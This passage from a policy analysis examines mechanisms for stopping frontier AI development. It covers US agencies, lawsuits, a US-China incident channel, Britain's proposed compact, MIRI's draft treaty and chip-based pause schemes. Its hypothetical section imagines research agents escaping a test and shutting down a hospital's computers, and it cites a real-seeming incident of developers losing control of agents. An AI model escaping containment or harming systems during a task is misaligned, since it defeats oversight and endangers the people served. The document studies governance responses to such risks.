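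The centre is also small and politically weak. It receives $10 million a year and has no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

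The centre had only a marginal role in the June action against Anthropic. It seems to have tested the model a few days before the directive, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

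Two proposals in Congress would strengthen the centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Under either proposal, developers could still ignore what the testers told them, so Amodei's plan would need a further law.

### Courts

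A court can stop a company without an AI law. On 12 November, four non-profit groups asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

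The groups say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms. This claim matters because California requires anyone who sues under that law to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss in a 2023 case against the health insurer Aetna.

The order the plaintiffs want would be close to a coordinated pause, since it would bind five leading American developers at once. The plaintiffs are unlikely to get all of it. A California judge considering a temporary order weighs their chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The companies can show that a halt would cost them billions, while much of the harm alleged in the complaint has not happened yet. The companies will probably also argue that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to stop an industry.

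Narrower orders seem more realistic. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge would find that condition hard to apply, because researchers don't agree on how to show that a model is aligned.

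A judge is harder to lobby than an agency. A company under a court order can also ask the judge to modify it when circumstances change, which gives court-ordered stops a way to end. Neither the EU's power nor the Kill Switch bill includes one.

Courts can be slow. OpenAI responded to Florida's motion by pointing to its September pause. The company ended the pause on 1 October, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Judges can issue emergency orders within days, though they would have to rely heavily on experts the two sides choose.

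### How a stopped system reopens

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it or when a system may resume.

Perez thinks lawmakers pay too much attention to the off switch. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. A workable law would also have to specify who may use the button, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

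To see what was missing in practice, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. After screening, 1,213 incidents remained, and in roughly 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle to preventing informational, economic or societal harm was mostly a lack of legal authority. For physical harm and for AI agents, it was mostly a lack of technical means. If the classifications are right, giving an official the power to stop agents will achieve little unless someone also builds the technical means to do it.

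For this reason, Perez wants developers to have a duty to keep their systems stoppable. Officials would also have emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on. An order to a data centre could work even if the developer had lost control of its agents, though stopping agents that run in several data centres would take several orders.

Perez focuses mainly on halting systems already in operation, but developers that have paused training also need to know when they can resume. The return of Fable 5 is a partial model for this. The government let access return in stages, ending with a worldwide relaunch on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the known way around the safeguards. Doing this in stages lets officials check the evidence at each step and reverse course before everyone is using the model again.

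A law could set the steps for restarting in advance by requiring every stop order to state what evidence would end it and when officials must review it. An order against a training run might first allow small experiments, then a full run, and only later let the new model help with research on its successor. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a restart easier by requiring companies to preserve a stopped system's weights and operating records, but it doesn't include steps for restarting.

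### Who would control the regulator

Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture is when companies come to control the agency that is supposed to oversee them. Hot Air claims that Anthropic or people connected to it control every institution its proposed regulation would rely on. This is too sweeping, since the organisations that test Anthropic's models include CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

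Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, has a more plausible worry. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that the frontier companies can afford many lawyers, so they will write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which helps startups until they get close to the frontier. A stop would also set back the existing leaders more than anyone else, because it would halt their work while others caught up.

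Regulatory capture could just as easily produce a regulator that rarely stops anyone. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI says Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, regardless of what its chief executive writes in his essays.

Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. One remedy is to let any of several bodies order a stop. Suppose that a federal agency, a state regulator and a court each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stop 5 percent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8 percent of the dangerous models, but together they wrongly stop 14 percent of the safe ones. A developer would also need all three to agree before it could resume. Amodei's outline leaves some room for this arrangement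 because he wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government.

Political pressure can distort both go and stop signals. A president who wants to stay ahead of China may push for an early go, while one who dislikes a company may stop it without good reason. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the head of CAISI. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If rivals suspect that the government has stopped a model out of hostility, the stop gives them little information about the danger and no reason to halt their own work.

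Moving CAISI closer to the White House might bring it more money and influence, but rivals and the public would then find its go signals harder to trust. Publishing the test results behind each decision would help, but the administration has done the opposite.

### Expertise and speed

Transformer describes CAISSI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. But the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, so more funding would probably close part of the gap.

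Testing AI agents would be hard even with more money. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act in the real world, even when they do something as simple as booking a flight. Testers who check only whether an agent made the right booking can miss a serious mistake along the way. Both expert officials and private auditors would face this problem.

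Sacks compares pre-release testing to the queue at a motor vehicle office. He says aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime. Amodei shares some of this worry and admits that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. But the June directive shows that a government can stop a model within hours once it has the power. Delays are more likely while Congress is writing the law and, after a stop, while officials decide whether the model is safe enough to resume.

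A slow agency could also let developers release untested models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block the release. Under that framework, the developer may release the model if CAISI doesn't finish in time, so an agency with too few staff to finish in time would give go signals by default.

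### After the November elections

The Trump administration has refused to slow AI down. Trump has called warnings about the technology a "hoax" and cites the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. The frontier-model section of his June executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

Yet a week after he signed that order, his administration became the first in the United States to order an AI company to restrict a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The administration seems more willing to stop a particular model than to accept a rule that would apply to everyone, but a coordinated pause needs such a rule.

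Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections and take over in January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, says that AI will be a top priority. Trump, who remains president, still prefers that companies regulate themselves, though Boston 25 News reports that he has expressed openness to more guardrails.

Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations, due around the start of February, should give a first indication of whether Trump would sign a law that let an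 agency stop a model.

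## Signals agreed between states

If the US government stopped every American developer, the stop would gain only as much time as foreign developers needed to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but they show why a lasting stop needs at least those two countries and would soon need others. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

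An agreement between two governments also makes coordination easier. In the assurance game with five developers, a developer would pause only if it thought each rival was about 90 percent likely to pause. If two governments could each enforce a stop at home, each would need to be only a little more than two-thirds confident that the other would stop, assuming their payoffs were similar.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

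American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Later that month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

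*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again by November, while China's State Council announced an AI dialogue that would meet in November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference does little harm while the talks stay general, but the governments would need a shared definition before either could tell whether an incident counted.

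The channel is still mostly an intention. The White House did not say when it would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In November, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

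The two sides scheduled the next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December neither government appeared to have said publicly whether it took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in every major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. An understanding that only one side describes would be a poor basis for a stop, because neither government could show that the other had broken it.

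A working channel could still prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and could carry the evidence for a joint stop. But a warning sent through it would be a private message between officials, so the two governments would have to follow it with a joint public statement if they wanted developers to stop together.

The states would also need officials who can act on a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise a response. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

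Placing the dialogue within the trade talks helps because Bessent and He already know each other and report to their presidents. But the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, and a quarrel over tariffs or rare minerals could interrupt the AI talks too.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

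Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that Britain use the presidency to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He set out the substance of the proposal before a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is the government's own account of this "Manchester Compact". It lists four guardrails:

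- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would supply evidence for a stop. None of the four covers what should trigger a stop or who could call one. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the standards included measurable limits, governments could later adopt those limits as common triggers.

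Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, but accepts that the world can't wait until then to act, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. He was responding partly to a letter in which the AI Security Institute said, with a good deal of uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

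British officials have talked of a "coalition of the willing", but the compact would need American and Chinese approval to have much effect, and few people know what form it will take. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, suggests that Burnham will start private talks in Miami instead of seeking an agreement there. The G20 decides by consensus and can't bind its members. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Britain could still build support among countries that don't have the leading developers or a veto over them, and those countries would matter once a US–China stop had to extend beyond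 the two.

### What governments need before they can halt anything

Governments could decide to halt AI development in one meeting, but they would need much longer to prepare to carry it out, because they would first have to find the chips, know what they are being used for and have the legal power to switch them off. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that governments could build this capacity in advance. The capacity they describe includes locating chips, controlling the manufacture of new ones, monitoring how owners use chips, tracking research, and stopping dangerous models from spreading.

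Chips are the easiest part of AI development to control, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. Governments could find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections and intelligence. They would also have to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one, since most proposals would let people keep using existing AI. At first, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant monitors built into the hardware could do some of this work. A more drastic idea is to make chips that cannot train models.

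Because training methods keep improving, governments would also have to check what researchers are working on. This is harder than counting chips in a building, because a researcher can keep an idea for a better training method in their head.

A government can build this capacity without intending to use it soon. Someone who thinks a halt would be a mistake today might still want the option, as many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But building it costs money, exposes commercial secrets and gives officials a power that later governments may use differently.

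In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. At least two US presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036, would fall between the agreement and the restart, so presidents who had not negotiated the agreement would have to uphold it. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, has made shorter-term proposals for preparing governments to act in an AI crisis.

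### A standing halt governed by two states

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. Their draft agreement would ban progress towards superintelligent AI until people could build it safely, which might take decades.

One proposed agreement between states would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that amount.

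Owners could not keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Anyone who wanted to break the upper limit quickly would therefore need more chips than they could legally keep unmonitored.

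An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council would vote by majority, so while it had only two members, both would have to consent to any decision put to a vote. This veto would favour caution because large training runs would already be illegal, and a deadlock would leave the halt in place. The council's most important public signal would therefore be a "go" decision allowing such runs.

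If more states joined the council later, the voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose that it is safe to resume, and that each member is independently 80 percent likely to accept the evidence. Two members would both agree 64 percent of the time. A council of five would agree only 33 percent of the time if it required unanimity, but 94 percent of the time if it required a simple majority. Washington and Beijing might not accept majority rule, though, because the other three members could outvote them both.

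The council could prohibit a particular model without evidence that it was dangerous. MIRI starts from the view that nobody can align a superintelligence, and uses training compute as a proxy for danger. Evidence of a breach could come from chip monitoring, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and each country's own intelligence services.

Violators could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of access to chips. As a last resort, the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project. These penalties might deter a small country, but sanctions on the United States or China would be costly for everybody, and disrupting either country's projects could start a war. For either of these two founders, the most credible penalty is that the other would resume development. The same threat sustained the nuclear test moratorium.

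### A halt built into the hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button, a worldwide system that would block any training run above a fixed amount of compute. It would rely less on a council and would place controls in the chips themselves, along the supply chain, and in national and international rules about who may make, sell or use chips.

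The hardware controls include limits on the number of operations a cluster can perform, restrictions on how many chips can work together, and licences that a chip needs to keep running. The issuer could signal a stop by declining to renew the licences, and the chips would stop when their current ones expired. Each renewal would be a go signal, and the issuer would have enormous power.

Crossing the limit would trigger a stop without a vote. This may be necessary because a large cluster could reach the limit in less time than most committees need to schedule a meeting. Regulatory proposals often mention a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and special attention to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours.

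People would still have to choose the limit and keep changing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly, and want regulators to be able to revise the limit quickly. The panel would use broad capability tests to see when a model had matched the previous best with less compute, then lower the limit accordingly. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over two years. The ceiling often mentioned in proposals and MIRI's much stricter one are therefore only about two years of progress apart.

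The hardware could enforce some penalties in advance by not running. Officials could also seize illegal chips and fine data centres, and use audits and inspections to find violations the hardware had not detected.

The biggest weakness is timing. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that several of the mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Even if chipmakers made these changes tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would lack them, so governments would need human inspectors for years.

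| | US–China channel | Manchester Compact | MIRI's draft | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would give a stop or go signal | Nobody; officials exchange warnings | Nobody so far | The Executive Council | Regulators set the limit; hardware applies it |
| How they would decide | No procedure announced | G20 consensus on the compact itself | The US and China must both agree at first | An expert panel advises; no vote when a run reaches the limit |
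| Evidence | Incident reports | Standards, incident reports and independent checks | Training compute, chip monitoring, inspections and intelligence | Training compute, audits and supply-chain records |
| Penalty | None | None announced | Sanctions, visa bans, lost access to chips, disruption | Blocked runs, seized chips, fines |

### A serious incident on a Monday

Suppose that on 7 December 2026, research agents at an American developer escape from a test and shut down a Shanghai hospital's computers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the US–China channel would probably cover incidents such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

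Under today's arrangements, the hospital's staff would know within minutes that their systems had failed, but not why. Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers over the next few days. The developer could easily learn of its role even later. In July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. At the same pace, the developer in this example would disclose its role on 14 December.

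Beijing could try to warn Washington sooner if the channel were working. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Without such rules, an American official who received the warning would probably start by calling the developers to ask whether their agents had caused the incident.

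Once the developer knew, it could stop its own agents at any time. The Commerce Department could restrict foreign access to a model already on sale, but this model is unreleased, and no American law lets officials halt its training. China could stop Chinese developers, though it would have little reason to stop them for an American company's mistake. The first good opportunity for a joint stop would be Trump and Xi's meeting in Miami on 14 December, which was scheduled for other reasons. They would have no agreed definition of the work to stop, no inspectors and no condition for restarting.

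If MIRI's agreement had been in force for some years, the developer could not have been training a new frontier model, but the incident could still have happened because old models would still have been running. Detection might not have been much faster, since the inspectors would have been looking for illegal training and might not have noticed what a permitted model was doing on somebody else's network.

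The response could be much faster. China would have a seat on the council and could raise the matter on Monday. Inspectors would know where the large clusters were and could help trace the attack to one of them, perhaps by Tuesday. The US government could then order that facility to shut the agents down. By Wednesday, the council could publicly suspend approval for medium-sized training runs in every member country while investigators looked for the cause. All developers would hear the same announcement and could expect inspectors to check that their rivals obeyed.

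That timetable assumes both governments want to act. If Washington denied that an American model was responsible, it could block new restrictions in the council, and the agents would keep running until Washington changed its mind. The ban on large training runs would remain in force.

| | Today | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The hospital, then Chinese investigators | The same |
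| When investigators identify the source | Perhaps a week later | Perhaps the next day, with help from inspectors |
| Who can stop the agents | The developer | The developer, or the US government through the monitored facility |
| Who can call a joint stop | The two presidents, if they improvise one | The Executive Council |
| Earliest joint stop | 14 December | Around 9 December |

### Would authoritarian states cheat?

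The most common worry about any agreement with China is secret breaches. A Chinese developer could continue AI work in a military facility, and a researcher who reported it might go to prison. The checks on research that MIRI proposes depend partly on interviews and whistleblowers, so they would work less well in China than in the United States.

The checks on chips depend less on anyone's honesty. If a government wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, 100 times MIRI's limit, in 90 days, it would need about 13,000 H100s on the assumptions above, worth roughly $400 million. It could hide them in one large facility and hope that nobody noticed the purchases or the electricity use. Or it could spread them over about 800 sites, each small enough to be legal without monitoring, and find a way to make them work together.

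A smaller breach would be easy, since about 130 chips spread over eight sites could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 90 days. Verification would therefore catch a secret frontier project much more reliably than a modest one, but modest projects become more dangerous as training methods improve. How long a pause stays verifiable depends largely on how well the restrictions on research slow that improvement.

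Distrust is also mutual. China would have to consider that an American agency might continue development in secret, and the draft would let each country use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance. Inspectors would inevitably see some things the host would rather hide. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement, along with economic losses and giving up the American lead.

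### Does the weaker side gain by stalling?

A country that is behind could drag out negotiations while it catches up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

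Stalling helps the country that is behind only if the leader slows down during the talks. If American developers continued at full speed until the agreement took effect, China would gain nothing from an extra three months of talks. If they paused when talks began and Chinese developers didn't, every month of delay would shrink the American lead. The risk of stalling is therefore a good reason not to pause as a gesture before negotiating, but a weaker reason not to negotiate. A common start date, with inspectors already in place, would remove most of the advantage of stalling.

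The weaker side could also use the pause to stockpile chips, as the Soviet Union prepared new tests during the nuclear moratorium. This worry has some force because Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips and therefore has the most to gain from extra time. MIRI's draft would address it by tracking new chips from the factory onwards and keeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

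On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. To China, a stop under those conditions could look like a way to make the American advantage permanent. China would probably want some relief from the controls in return, and the United States would probably see that relief as what China had been stalling for. A deal might have to start with something that requires neither side to give up its position, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

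### Would a world body hold too much power?

An institution that could inspect private data centres, restrict research and forbid people to train models would be powerful, and citizens could not vote it out. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates more. The restrictions on research are especially worrying because officials could stretch a ban on dangerous algorithms to cover work they disliked for other reasons.

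MIRI's council would start with two governments, each able to veto the other, and would not be a world government. Neither government wants to hand its security to an independent body. Other countries have more reason to object, since they would have to accept limits set by two rivals that both have large AI industries. MIRI proposes offering them security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses, while keeping sanctions in reserve for those that still refuse, an approach some would call bullying.

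Limiting the council's powers would reduce the danger. The council could have authority over large training runs and concentrations of chips, but not over how people use ordinary AI products. It could publish the evidence behind each decision, and the research restrictions could expire unless members renewed them. The Compute Pause Button needs such limits even more, because an official who can stop chips by withholding a licence doesn't have to persuade a court, a developer or another government first.

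## The claim that AI development cannot be stopped

Stop signals, laws and treaties would all be pointless if AI development could not be stopped. People who claim that it cannot be stopped usually have good evidence for a narrow version of the claim but treat it as evidence for a much broader one.

### Five claims in one sentence

"AI development cannot be stopped" can mean any of these:

- one company cannot stop it;
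- all Western companies together cannot stop it;
- one state cannot stop it;
- no feasible agreement between states can stop it;
- people can delay it but cannot prevent it.

The evidence that a single company cannot stop AI development is strong. When OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in 2026, their rivals kept releasing models. The claims that Western companies or a single state could not stop it are also fairly strong, since Chinese developers would probably continue if only Americans stopped.

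None of this shows that an agreement would fail. One company can't stop the race because its rivals keep going, and an agreement is meant to make them stop too.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs article *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* takes Washington's June order against Anthropic as a sign that knowledge "cannot be uninvented", and concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI rather than try to stop AI development. But one government's order to one company is weak evidence of what several governments could do together. The article also argues that nobody can verify frontier capability. That argument is more relevant to agreements between governments, although an agreement could count chips instead.

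The claim that people can only delay AI is compatible with a pause, which is temporary. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power away from capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They think that a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover but that governments could use it to set up something more durable.

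### "Cannot" and "should not"

Amodei calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. These are reasons not to stop, but they do not show that stopping is impossible. He even says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be safe.

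The potential benefits of AI are a serious reason not to delay it. Amodei started out as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to around 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives on average, each year of delay would have to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by about 1 in 13,000. People who fear AI think even a short delay would easily do that, while people who expect no safety gains from a delay see only the harm. People could keep using existing models during a pause, so they would still get some of the benefits.

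The worry about authoritarian states is strongest when only democracies stop. If China then built far more capable AI, it might gain military and economic power that no democracy could match. A verified joint stop would greatly reduce this danger but not eliminate it, because a closed society can hide a project more easily than an open society can.

Stopping also looks worse to people who think the danger is small. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the 2023 petition, humanity has survived and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent. The article appeared on 7 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, so it could not consider the best evidence that developers can lose control of their agents.

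Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats feasibility and desirability as separate questions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Participants in an earlier debate, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, also disagreed about both. The distinction matters because opponents of a stop can conveniently say that it is impossible instead of arguing about how much risk the benefits justify.

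### The argument in four premises

The best case for "cannot" goes like this:

1. If one developer or country stops, its rivals continue.
2. The leading states will not agree to stop together.
3. If they did agree, nobody could enforce the agreement.
4. If enforcement worked at first, more efficient training methods would soon defeat it.

Therefore no stop can last. If rivals would continue, only an agreement could work, and any one of the other three premises would rule one out. Someone who gave each of those three an independent 50 percent chance of being false would put the chance of a lasting stop at 12.5 percent.

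But the premises are not independent. Better verification makes a stop easier to enforce, and governments are more likely to agree to a stop they can verify. If there were a 50 percent chance that enforcement would work and last, and an 80 percent chance that governments would agree if it did, the chance of a lasting stop would be 40 percent.

### Would rivals continue?

If one leading AI developer stopped, the others would probably continue, but there are few of them and they might slow down. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Most countries and companies could not take over if the leaders stopped.

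Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models whose outputs they could train on (distillation), and worse algorithms to steal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. An American stop could therefore gain some time even if the rival did not stop, but after that the rival would determine how fast the most advanced AI improved.

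### Will the leading states refuse?

Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore considers a global pause "structurally unlikely" (*Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). Distrust of AI companies adds to distrust between governments. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public only days before it called for a slowdown.

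The view that AI development is unlikely to be stopped is a political forecast, and such forecasts can change quickly. The Soviet Union walked out of talks with the United States on medium-range missiles in November 1983. Four years later it signed a treaty that eliminated them, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the two countries let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, though he is fairly pessimistic overall. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argues that this change has already begun. He reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry in November, and argues that voters want a pause on AI. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, campaigns for a pause himself, and voters can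 oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without wanting a pause on AI. Still, the results show that the industry can lose politically.

### A pause built on chips that can't train

The most detailed answer to the claim that nobody could enforce a stop is a working paper that Krueger and more than two dozen other researchers published in early October 2026. It proposes a "hardwired" pause. Today's AI chips can both train models and run them. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which are for running finished models, for example to answer a question.

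Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that training requires certain operations that the new chips would restrict. The chips could also block any model that had not met safety standards. People could keep using approved models and building data centres for them. As production of the new chips grew, the old ones would go out of use. Some could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

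One way to make such a chip is to build a model's weights permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas that does this with a small Meta model of eight billion parameters. Taalas claims the chip is very fast, but nobody has published independent tests. The chip can still load small adjustments to the model, so its behaviour is not completely fixed.

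Chips like this sell poorly when developers replace their models every few months. *Exstill* (2026) describes them as "obsolete the moment the model changes", a drawback that a pause would largely remove. *Exstill* proposes a more flexible chip, which fixes a model's architecture but lets the owner load new weights. This chip would suit a pause less well, because someone could secretly train a model with the same architecture and run it on legal chips. A rule that allows "inference-only" chips would therefore need to specify whether they can load new weights.

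The plan relies on a supply chain with very few alternative suppliers. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) explains that only ASML supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Chinese AI chip output in 2026 at only 1 to 2 percent of US production.

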